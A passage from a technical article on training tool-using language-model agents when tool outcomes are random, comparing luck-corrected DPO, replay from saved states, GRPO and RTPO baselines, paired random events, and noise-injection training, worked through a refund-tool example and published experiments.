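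A thousand such labels rule out gaps below about 5.8 at the usual 5 per cent level, but they fit a gap of 6 nearly as well as one of 40, and the better tool is different in those two cases. The successful fast run has a reward of +5, so the fast tool is the right choice if a failure has a reward above −7.5 and the wrong choice if the reward is lower. Even if the +5 were known exactly, it would take about 5,400 unanimous labels to rule out a failure reward above −7.5.

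This problem appears in Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons, which contains 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible range of returns. If α is ten times smaller, the bound is 100 times larger. For the logistic function, the slope is 0.25 when two runs have equal returns, 0.018 when their returns differ by 4, and 0.007 when they differ by 5.

Labellers could compare a double refund with a long delay, a long delay with a short one, and so on, instead of comparing the double refund only with a perfect run. Differences in Bradley-Terry scores add up along such a chain, so adding several moderate gaps can give an estimate of a large one. This works only if the intermediate outcomes exist and labellers judge all of them on the same scale. A developer who knows what a double refund costs could also enter the amount directly.

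### Correcting the direct loss for luck

A developer who wants to keep the direct loss can use the correction that Xiong and colleagues suggest, which adds the estimated luck in each run to its score. The estimate for one run is

Ĉ(τ) = Σ ( V̂(sₜ₊₁) − Ê[ V̂(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ,aₜ ] ),

where the hats mark estimates. The corrected loss for a preferred run τ_w and a rejected run τ_l is then

−log σ( score(τ_w) − score(τ_l) + Ĉ(τ_w) − Ĉ(τ_l) ).

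The difference between a pair's two luck estimates acts as a margin, a fixed amount added to the pair's score gap. In the refund task, the luck is +1.8 when the fast tool works and −2.7 when it fails. Let d be the fast tool's score minus the reliable tool's. The labels fit best when d + 1.8 = 0.5 for a successful call and when d − 2.7 = −4 for a failed one. Both equations give d = −1.3, so the two kinds of pair no longer imply different values of d.

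To estimate the margin, Xiong and colleagues propose building a value network from the Bellman equations, an approach they compare to earlier work by Richemond and colleagues. The network predicts the expected future return from each state, including the KL penalty. The developer then estimates the expected next value by Monte Carlo sampling, drawing several possible tool replies to the same call and averaging the network's predictions for them. Sampling several replies to the same message is possible with a simulated customer but not with a real one.

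The value network also needs numerical rewards to learn from, but preference data contain only choices. The rewards can come from a program or from a reward model that the developer fits. The corrected method then needs most of the parts of reinforcement learning, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this blurs the distinction between the two approaches.

The natural way to check a value network's estimates during training is to square the difference between the value of an action and the reward plus the value of the next state. But even perfect values have an average squared error of 4.86 on calls to the fast tool, because the outcome varies. An algorithm that adjusts both values at once can lower this error by giving success and failure more similar values. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the smallest error that a separate helper function can achieve on the same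 data, which removes the part due to luck.

Values that are too similar produce margins that are too small. The table shows what the score gap would be with unlimited data if the network estimated every luck term at a fixed fraction of its true size.

| Estimated luck as a share of true luck | Fast tool's score gap, original utilities | Fast tool's score gap, utilities ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
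| 0% (ordinary DPO) | −0.49 | +0.39 |
| 50% | −0.67 | −4.0 |
| 100% | −1.3 | −13 |
| 150% | −2.15 | −22 |

Even a half-sized correction makes the agent prefer the reliable tool at the larger utilities, although the gap is still much too small. Its errors leave the estimated luck centred on zero. A wrong estimate of how often the tool fails is worse because it shifts that centre. Suppose the value network's estimate of each outcome's worth is correct, but its failure rate for the fast tool is 10 per cent. The call's expected value would then be 1.05, the margins would be +0.45 and −4.05, and the fitted gap would be +0.05, which is exactly the gap between the tools that the network's estimates imply. With this correction, the ranking of the tools depends on the network's estimate of the failure rate, and more preference labels can't fix a ranking that is wrong for this reason.

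### Running the agent again from the same point

A developer can also measure the average outcome instead of predicting it. If the environment can save its state, the developer restores the state from just before a decision, takes one of the possible actions, lets the agent finish the task, and repeats this many times for each action. The average return for each action estimates its value, so the developer can label which decision was better even though every measurement comes from an outcome.

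The number of runs depends on how close the actions are. To distinguish success rates of 70 and 60 per cent at two standard errors, the developer needs n runs of each, where

2 · √( (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n ) = 0.1.

This gives n = 180, or 360 runs total. Pairwise comparisons reach the same standard with about 175 pairs, or 350 runs, so repeated runs don't reduce the number of runs needed when the outcome is just success or failure. But repeated runs also measure the size of the difference, which matters when outcomes vary in value.

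The refund tools are easier to tell apart. The reliable tool always returns 1, and the fast tool's return has a standard deviation of 2.2, so after 12 calls to the fast tool, the gap of 1.3 between their average returns is about two standard errors. The fast tool's measured average would still come out ahead about 2 per cent of the time. Multiplying all the utilities by ten changes neither the number of calls needed nor this error rate, because the gap and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. Rare disasters are harder to measure. If a tool deletes a customer's records once in a thousand calls, there is an 84 per cent chance that 180 runs will include no deletions.

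How the developer combines the results also matters. Xiong and colleagues describe an existing method for grading steps in mathematical reasoning, in which the model finishes the problem several times from each step. One version scores the step by the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer, and another gives full credit if any attempt does. When tools behave randomly, the second version can give full credit to actions that rarely work. If the agent made 32 attempts, an action that works 5 per cent of the time would earn full credit in 81 per cent of cases.

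Continuations from a saved state must also vary by chance as they would in the real environment. If the snapshot includes the random number generator, every continuation may have the same timeout, and averaging won't remove the effect of luck. Hidden conditions can bias the average in a less obvious way. Suppose a tool works 76 per cent of the time overall but always fails during an outage, which the agent can't detect in advance. If the developer saves the state during an outage, every continuation fails, and the tool looks useless. To avoid this, the developer should redraw hidden conditions that fit what the agent has seen, or average over many separate tasks.

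With numerical returns, there is also a way to train directly on single continuations. The developer fits the difference in scores to the difference in returns by minimising the squared error. For the refund tools, this means minimising

0.6 · (d − 0.5)² + 0.4 · (d + 4)²,

which gives d = −1.3. Squared error is smallest at the average, so luck cancels over many pairs without a value network. The logistic loss doesn't have this property when the label records only which run was better. Large differences in luck still make training noisy, however, and the method needs returns on a meaningful scale.

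### One average for a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a simpler average. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples several complete runs from the same prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each run's reward. Every token in a run then gets the same credit. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that the group mean estimates the value of the prompt, but a later turn should be compared with the value of the situation the agent has reached. At turn h, the resulting error in the advantage is

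(rewards already received) + V(s_h) − V(s₀).

Suppose the agent picks each refund tool half the time. After a failure, it either hands the case to staff, for a total utility of −1, or ignores the problem, for −3, again with equal probability. The value of the prompt is then 0.55, and the value after a failure is −2. Handing the case over has a true advantage of −1 − (−2) = +1. Measured against the group's expected mean, which is also 0.55, its advantage is −1 − 0.55 = −1.55. Training therefore lowers the probability of the best response to a failure whenever the agent samples that response.

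Mishra and colleagues call this a bias and write that it grows linearly with the turn number. That can happen if the agent earns a reward at every turn. When the only reward comes at the end, the agent has not yet received any, so the error is just the difference between the two values.

The poor baseline mainly adds noise to training. Training pushes down the probability of handing over, but it pushes harder against ignoring the failure, which gets −3.55. The two probabilities must add up to one, so handing over still becomes more likely on average. Mishra and colleagues' derivation shows that subtracting any amount that depends only on the state leaves the expected update unchanged, and both parts of the error are fixed once the agent has reached a state. Common extra steps, such as clipping updates or dividing by the spread of rewards, can also change the update's expected direction. The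 paper's experiments trained a model on single-turn mathematics problems, so they don't show how much this noise slows learning over several turns.

### Sibling runs from one snapshot

Comparing runs that have reached the same situation removes the baseline problem. *RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this by having the agent complete one run while the environment saves a snapshot before each turn. Training then works backwards from the last turn. From each snapshot, the current agent generates several "sibling" runs, each with its own response for that turn, and continues them to the end. A sibling's advantage is its final reward minus the siblings' average, and training applies it only to the tokens of the turn right after the snapshot.

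Working backwards helps when the value of an early choice depends on how the agent handles later problems. In the version of the refund task where staff can repair a failure cheaply, the fast tool is worth 1.1 to an agent that hands failures to staff and −0.3 to one that ignores them. Training on the failure first teaches the agent to hand it over, so the later comparison of tools uses the higher value. This works only if the original run included a failed refund, because the siblings start only from situations that the original run reached.

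Li and colleagues split the difference between a run's reward and the overall average into three parts: the advantage of the current response, the effect of the situation the agent had already reached, and chance after the response. Siblings share the same situation, so its effect cancels when they are compared. According to their theorem, a sibling's estimated advantage is, in expectation, proportional to its true advantage, apart from an error that shrinks as the group grows. Also by the theorem, the estimate has a lower mean squared error than one based on whole runs whenever different situations have different values.

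Even with the theorem, luck still affects each sibling's advantage, because each response gets only one continuation. If siblings choose each refund tool half the time, their average return is about 0.35. A successful fast call gets an advantage of +1.15, more than the reliable tool's +0.65, and a failed one gets −3.35. Over many groups, the fast tool's average is 0.6 × 1.15 − 0.4 × 3.35 = −0.65, which is its true expected advantage. Reinforcement learning can use these noisy values because it averages them directly. If a developer ranked the siblings and used the best and worst as a DPO pair, lucky calls would again win too many comparisons.

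The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with a calculator and web search and tested on six sets of math problems and two sets of knowledge questions. SeeUPO is an earlier method that also trains turn by turn.

| Method | Average score on eight tests | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | HotpotQA (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.0 | 3.3 | 54.5 |
| GRPO | 53.7 | 10.0 | 53.4 |
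| SeeUPO | 57.7 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| RTPO | 61.7 | 33.3 | 64.9 |

RTPO had the highest average, 8 points above GRPO and 4 above SeeUPO. The abstract reports improvements of 21.50 and 10.76 per cent, but these figures are RTPO's percentage gain over the untrained model minus each competing method's gain. Relative to the competing methods' scores, the improvements are about 15 and 7 per cent. On the knowledge questions, RTPO made almost three times as many tool calls as SeeUPO, which may account for some of its lead there.

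Better credit for individual turns explains only part of these results. With RTPO, the model also sees the same text during training as it did when it generated the run, which wasn't always true of the other methods. When Li and colleagues gave every method the full history, RTPO averaged 79.1 per cent on four mathematics tests and ARPO, which branches runs partway through, averaged 78.2. That 0.9-point lead is modest evidence for the sibling comparison, and ARPO scored higher on AIME 2024, with 73.3 to RTPO's 66.7.

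Another experiment compared generating new continuations with reusing ones from before the latest updates. New continuations raised correct answers from 24 to 30 out of 103 on GAIA, a test of research with tools, but lowered them from 261 to 254 out of 2,096 on another knowledge test. None of these comparisons changes how random the tools are, so they can't measure how much of RTPO's benefit comes from handling luck.

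### Averaging preferences instead of returns

Some multi-turn methods average the probability that a run will be preferred, without estimating its return. Wang and colleagues show how to do this when preferences depend only on how runs end. Two copies of the agent attempt the task separately, a labeller compares the results, and the preferred copy gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. Each copy then improves with a reinforcement learning method designed for rewards that change as the other copy changes. The average of their policies over time approaches a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

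This handles random transitions correctly if the goal is to win comparisons, but in the refund task with the larger utilities it would teach the agent to use the fast tool every time. Wang and colleagues note that the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest expected return if preferences follow a utility model and transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, the two can differ. Shani and colleagues (2024) also train chat models over several turns under general preferences. Such methods suit tasks where no single reward scale can describe what people want, but not a shop where a double refund is far worse than a slow one, unless the labels compare decisions instead of results.

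### Costs and simulator needs

Repeated runs require the most computation of these approaches. For a ten-turn task, eight complete runs, a typical group for GRPO, require the agent to write 80 turns. An RTPO-style scheme with seven siblings at every turn requires 395, because siblings from the first turn have ten turns to write, those from the second have nine, and so on. Measuring two actions at every turn with 180 continuations each would require 19,800, so a developer would measure only a few important decisions that precisely.

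The scheme also requires restoring the environment, which is easy for a database in a test system but impossible once a payment has gone out. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only new runs from the start of the task, though these still require a realistic simulator or permission to experiment on real customers. It takes more compute than DPO because the agent has to keep generating runs throughout training.

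The margin correction can work with old runs alone if they contain enough similar tool calls to estimate the average outcome. For example, from 1,000 logged calls to the fast refund tool, the developer would know its failure rate to within about 3 percentage points at two standard errors. If the developer also knows the value of each outcome, they can estimate the gap between the tools as −1.3, give or take 0.14. The estimate is less reliable if failures depend on the customer, the time of day or what the agent did earlier, because the developer then has to estimate a separate rate for each situation.

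## Comparing rollouts under the same random events

Averaging takes many runs because random events differ from run to run. In a simulator, a developer can instead compare two runs under the same random events, a technique called common random numbers. If a tool fails in one run, it also fails in the other, so the failure can't explain why one did better.

Suppose two copies of the same agent each make one call to a tool that fails 20 per cent of the time, and the task succeeds only if the call does. If the failures are independent, one copy succeeds and the other fails in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of pairs, and a labeller who judges by results prefers the lucky copy. If the copies share the random draw, they always succeed or fail together, so the labeller has no reason to prefer either one.

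More generally, if Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes of two runs,

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 · Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

Using the same random draws for two runs doesn't change how often each succeeds on its own, so the average difference between their outcomes stays the same. If the shared events tend to help both runs or hurt both, the outcomes have positive covariance, and the difference varies less than it would for independent runs, which have zero covariance.

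Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared learned tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using 44 runs. The basic income lowered wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Analysing the runs as pairs with shared randomness gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.027 to 0.052 for the reduction, while analysing them as independent runs gave an interval that included zero. Sharma notes that pairing increases the variance of the estimated difference if the covariance between paired outcomes is negative, which can happen when events that help one policy hurt the other.

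Ng and Jordan (2000) used this technique for policy search in *PEGASUS*, scoring every candidate policy on the same fixed set of random scenarios. In a small grid world where 20 per cent of moves went in a random direction, they found good policies with surprisingly few scenarios.

### Attaching draws to events

A simulator usually takes its random numbers in order from a sequence determined by a starting number called the seed. Two runs with the same seed get the same sequence but may use its numbers for different events. Suppose one agent issues a refund immediately and another looks up the order first. If every tool call takes the next number, the first agent's refund uses the first number and the second agent's refund uses the second, so the refund may fail for only one of them.

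Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, illustrate the problem with a simulated vaccine that has no effect. The program still draws a random number to check whether the vaccine protects each recipient, which shifts every later draw. As a result, some people catch the disease in only one of the two simulations. Such misalignment can make the covariance between runs negative, in which case sharing a seed is worse than using independent runs.

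*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) partly solves this problem by giving each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers. Draws can still shift within a sequence, so Buffalo and colleagues calculate each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, called an event key. An extra event then doesn't change the numbers that other events receive.

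Sakib builds the key from the tool, the resource (such as an order) and the repeat number. The first attempt to refund an order has the same draw in every paired run, and the second attempt has its own draw. The key leaves out free text, so an agent can't get a new draw by rewording its reason for the refund. Runs with the same draws may still see different results, because rate limits and earlier changes to the order depend on what each agent has done.

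Whoever builds the simulation has to decide which random events count as the same across rollouts. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient who sees one health worker in the first simulation and another in the second. The random draw for infection could be tied to the appointment, so that both simulations share it, or to the two people involved, so that it differs. Similarly, if two refund tools depend on the same payment network, a developer could give them a shared draw for network failures. Including the tool's name in the key that generates the draw would treat their failures as unrelated.

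### How much of the reward is luck

Sakib calls the full set of environment draws a schedule. In a paired group, every run has the same schedule, but the agent still samples its own actions independently. For a fixed task and policy, the variance of the reward R has two parts:

Var(R) = σ²_env + σ²_pol

The first part, σ²_env, is the variance of the average reward across schedules. The second, σ²_pol, is the average variance among runs with the same schedule. The luck share is λ = σ²_env / Var(R).

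The difference in reward between two independent runs has variance 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol). Pairing runs under the same random events removes the σ²_env term and leaves 2σ²_pol, which reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the luck share λ. If λ is 0.35, a developer would need 1.54 times as many independent pairs as matched pairs to measure the difference equally well.

The luck share doesn't include all the variance due to luck. Suppose the agent chooses each refund tool half the time. Its average reward is 1.25 under schedules where the fast tool works and −1 under schedules where it fails, which gives σ²_env = 1.22. The total variance is 2.85, so the luck share is 43 per cent. Of the remaining 1.64, only 0.42 comes from the difference between the tools' expected values. The other 1.22 is also due to luck, but this luck affects only the runs that choose the fast tool. In this case, pairing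 removes half of the variance due to luck.

### Unbiased updates that can be noisier

Sakib studies group-relative reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes GRPO. The leave-one-out version estimates the update to the model as

g = (1/G) · Σ (Rᵢ − R̄₋ᵢ) · Sᵢ,

where G is the number of runs and R̄₋ᵢ is the mean reward of the other runs. Sᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of run i's actions, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make those actions more likely.

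Pairing doesn't bias this estimate, even though the same faults now affect both Rᵢ and R̄₋ᵢ. Sakib shows this by holding the schedule and the other runs fixed, which makes R̄₋ᵢ a constant. The probabilities of the agent's possible actions always add up to one, so changes in them cancel out and Sᵢ averages zero. Its product with R̄₋ᵢ therefore also averages zero. The remaining term, RᵢSᵢ, averages to the gradient of expected reward with or without pairing.

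If the mean includes the run itself, the expected update is multiplied by (G − 1)/G in both designs. The proof doesn't cover methods that also divide by the group's standard deviation.

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) shows that a baseline can depend on future random events without adding bias, if the agent's actions don't influence those events. In their example, an agent sends incoming jobs to one of two servers, and a burst of large jobs makes either choice look bad. Using a baseline specific to each sequence of jobs reduced the variance of the updates 50-fold and raised the test reward by 33 per cent. Pairing rollouts is well suited to luck such as a burst of large jobs, which affects every choice.

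Even when pairing makes reward differences less variable, it can make the updates more variable. Sakib derives an exact condition for a grader that marks a correct result as a failure with probability q. If the runs in a group share the grader's error, the group either gets the update an accurate grader would have produced or no update at all. With independent errors, a group usually gets some update, but it is noisier. Pairing lowers the total variance of the update, summed over the model's parameters, exactly when

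E‖g_c‖² < (1/G²) · E Σ rᵢ ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖².

Here g_c is the update from an accurate grader, rᵢ is 1 if run i is truly correct and 0 otherwise, and S̄ is the mean of the Sᵢ. Pairing therefore helps if the accurate update is small compared with how much the correct runs vary in direction.

When all eight runs in a group are correct, the accurate update is zero, so independent errors can only add noise. If each correct run had a 10 per cent chance (q) of being marked wrong, 57 per cent of such groups would have some runs marked wrong and others marked right. Pairing prevents this by exposing every run in the group to the same random events.

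In Sakib's counterexample, a single parameter controls the agent's choice between a right and a wrong action, which it takes with equal probability. The correct runs all push that parameter in the same direction. With eight runs and q at 10 per cent, pairing lowers the variance of reward differences by 9 per cent but more than doubles the variance of the update, from 0.0026 to 0.0058, because a shared error discards a large, useful update that independent errors would only have reduced.

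### The registered experiment

The condition doesn't apply to tool faults, which change the run itself as well as its grade, so their effect has to be measured experimentally. Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model in the simulated back office, with tool faults in one setting and grader errors in the other. Each setting used three random seeds, with one paired and one independent training run per seed. Every training run used 19,200 episodes in groups of eight.

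Sakib registered the predictions before all the runs except one pilot, which had already finished and was included in the results. The main criterion for each setting was that pairing raise average success over training by at least 3 percentage points, with an improvement for every seed. The table gives success rates in per cent, always judged by the true result.

| Setting and measure | Paired | Independent | Difference | Difference for each seed |
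|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults, average during training | 62.9 | 59.2 | +3.7 | +5.4, −0.2, +5.9 |
| Tool faults, final test | 66.8 | 61.8 | +5.1 | +4.0, +1.0, +10.2 |
| Grader errors, average during training | 86.4 | 86.2 | +0.3 | +0.1, +2.0, −1.3 |
| Grader errors, final test | 89.4 | 88.0 | +1.4 | +0.3, +2.7, +1.2 |

Pairing missed the main criterion in both settings. With tool faults, the average improvement was large enough, but one seed showed a tiny loss and the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.4 to +7.8 points. The 5.1-point gain on the final test is encouraging, but there were only three seeds. Repeating one of the grader-error runs on different hardware changed its average success during training by 5 points, more than pairing did in either setting.

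The luck share under tool faults was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. Sakib had adjusted the faults to make luck matter, so comparing rollouts under the same random events may help less in other environments. An early version of the simulator assigned faults by a call's position in the run, and its measured luck share was 0.03, about what the estimator gives when the fault schedule has no effect. Later versions assigned faults by event but also fixed other defects, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the change in how faults were assigned.

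Sakib also measured the variance of the updates at eight points in two of the training runs. Pairing lowered it at every point, by 21 to 30 per cent for grader errors and 40 to 63 per cent for tool faults. But six of the eight measurements came from the seed where pairing hadn't raised average success, so less noisy updates don't necessarily lead to faster learning.

Pairing also has a drawback, because the agent learns nothing from a group in which all eight runs get the same reward. Under tool faults, this happened in 52 to 54 per cent of paired groups, compared with about 13 per cent of independent ones. Some of the lost differences in reward would have been pure luck, but others might have been useful, and the counts don't show how many were of each kind.

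### What carries over to preference pairs

Sakib's agents learned from rewards, not preference labels, so the consequences for preference pairs are inferred rather than tested. Sharing random events helps most clearly when the agent made the same decisions in both runs. When both runs use the fast refund tool, they end differently in 48 per cent of independent pairs but always tie if they share a random draw.

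This matters most when a developer trains on the best and worst of several runs. The table assumes that the agent chooses each refund tool half the time and that a noiseless program ranks the runs.

| Runs per task | Best run used the fast tool, independent | Best run used the fast tool, paired | Pairs with different tools that favour the fast one, independent | Pairs with different tools that favour the fast one, paired |
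|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 60% |
| 8 | 94% | 60% | 75% | 60% |

With paired runs, taking more samples no longer gives the fast tool many more chances to be lucky, but most pairs that compare the two tools still favour the fast one, which is the wrong choice. Pairing cancels only luck that affects both runs, and the reliable tool always returns 1, so sharing draws doesn't change how often the fast tool wins. With utilities ten times larger and a Bradley-Terry labeller, the fast tool still wins 59.6 per cent of comparisons, and DPO still learns to prefer it.

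Sharing draws can also change which action wins when both are risky. Suppose three server conditions are equally likely, and tool X is worth 1, 2 and 3 in them while tool Y is worth 2, 3 and 0. X is better on average, by 2 to 1.67. When each run draws its condition independently, X wins 44 per cent of comparisons and Y wins 33 per cent. When the runs share a condition, Y wins 67 per cent, because it is slightly better in two conditions and much worse in the third. Pairing the runs therefore makes the labels worse here, since most of them now favour the tool with the lower average.

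When outcomes are just success or failure, the action with the higher success rate wins more often than it loses, whether or not the runs share draws. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) gives exact formulas for two language models that share the randomness they use to choose words. If the better model succeeds with probability p′ and the worse one with probability p, the better one wins a fraction p′(1 − p) of independent comparisons and loses a fraction p(1 − p′). If the better model also succeeds on every draw where the worse one does, then with shared randomness it wins a fraction p′ − p of comparisons and never loses.

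Suppose two actions succeed 70 and 60 per cent of the time. In independent runs, the better action wins 28 per cent of comparisons and loses 18 per cent. In the best case for pairing, it wins 10 per cent and ties the rest. Detecting the difference at two standard errors then takes about 36 pairs instead of 180. In experiments on standard benchmarks, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples when they compared similar models this way.

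If the developer discarded the ties, every remaining label would favour the better action, so the labels would put no limit on the gap DPO fits between the two scores, even though the success rates differ by only 10 points. If the developer instead counts each tie as half a win for each side, the better action's win rate is 55 per cent whether or not the rollouts are paired, and the fitted gap is 0.20. Pairing then makes the estimate more precise without changing what DPO learns from unlimited data.

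### Training with deliberate noise

Pairing changes which runs share tool failures, but not how often tools fail during training. *Learning to Act under Noise* instead adds failures so that the agent learns to cope with them. In its method, NoisyAgent, simulated users are vague, change their minds or add irrelevant details, and tools return errors, cut-off results, wrong information or unnecessary text.

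For each task, at most half of the 64 runs contain such noise. NoisyAgent compares noisy runs with other noisy runs and clean runs with clean ones, so a run isn't penalised just for being in the harder group. Two noisy runs can still encounter different faults. Training starts without noise, and the method adds more when the gap in success rate between clean and noisy runs falls below 5 percentage points.

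The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over six areas, including retail and food delivery. GSPO is the reinforcement learning method that NoisyAgent builds on.

| Model size and test | GSPO without noise | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, noisy | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| 8 billion, clean | 28.6 | 29.9 |
| 32 billion, noisy | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| 32 billion, clean | 35.9 | 37.7 |

The amount of noise in training mattered. On noisy food-delivery tasks, the smaller model scored 11.8 untrained, 16.0 after training without noise, 13.3 after training with noise in every run, and 21.5 with the full method. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* likewise found that frequent random failures harmed training. Still, training with noise can help a model handle unfamiliar faults. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on other kinds of noise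 and closed about 27 per cent of the performance gap that failures during a run had caused.

Sakib's results allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. In the final test with tool faults, agents trained without noise succeeded 56.4 per cent of the time, those trained with independent faults 61.8 per cent, and those trained with paired faults 66.8 per cent. Independent faults therefore added 5.4 percentage points, and pairing them added another 5.0. On clean tests, the agents trained without noise did best, succeeding 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 per cent for independent faults and 87.8 per cent for paired faults. NoisyAgent may have avoided this loss by keeping at least half of its runs clean.

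An agent can learn to retry a failed tool, but noise that removes information is harder to train for. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid 40 per cent of the sentences in a simulated customer's replies. On one customer-service benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with complete replies succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time with these customers, and one trained with incomplete replies succeeded 39.2 per cent. On another benchmark, the scores were 74.6 and 74.8 respectively. Training with incomplete replies didn't teach these agents to recover the missing information.

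### When runs can't share events

Pairing requires control over the random events, so it is impossible with live customers, live websites or real payments, which can't be replayed. A customer who has answered one agent, for example, can't answer another as if for the first time. Buffalo and colleagues describe the same limit in medical trials, where researchers see each patient's outcome only under the treatment that patient received.

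Simulated customers can also be hard to reproduce. Bao and colleagues report that they couldn't set a seed for the language model that played their customer. Even with a shared seed, two agents that ask different questions will get different answers, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores of very different models. A developer can still give both runs a customer with the same hidden facts, such as whether the order was a gift.

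Developers can also replay recorded events in training, as Mao and colleagues point out. A log of a payment service's outages would be suitable because the agent doesn't cause them. A recorded conversation wouldn't work, because the customer's replies depend on what the agent said.

If the runs have already happened, a developer can look for moments when they reached similar situations. Bao and colleagues have the agent write down what the task needs, what is still missing and what it has tried. Their method, STAGPO, compares turns with matching notes from different runs. With 40 per cent of sentences hidden, it raised a 2-billion-parameter agent's success from 72.0 to 76.8 per cent on one benchmark. The evidence is modest because three runs of a single configuration differed by up to 6.1 points. Like comparing sibling runs from a saved state, matching situations removes the luck that came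 before the turn but not what comes after.
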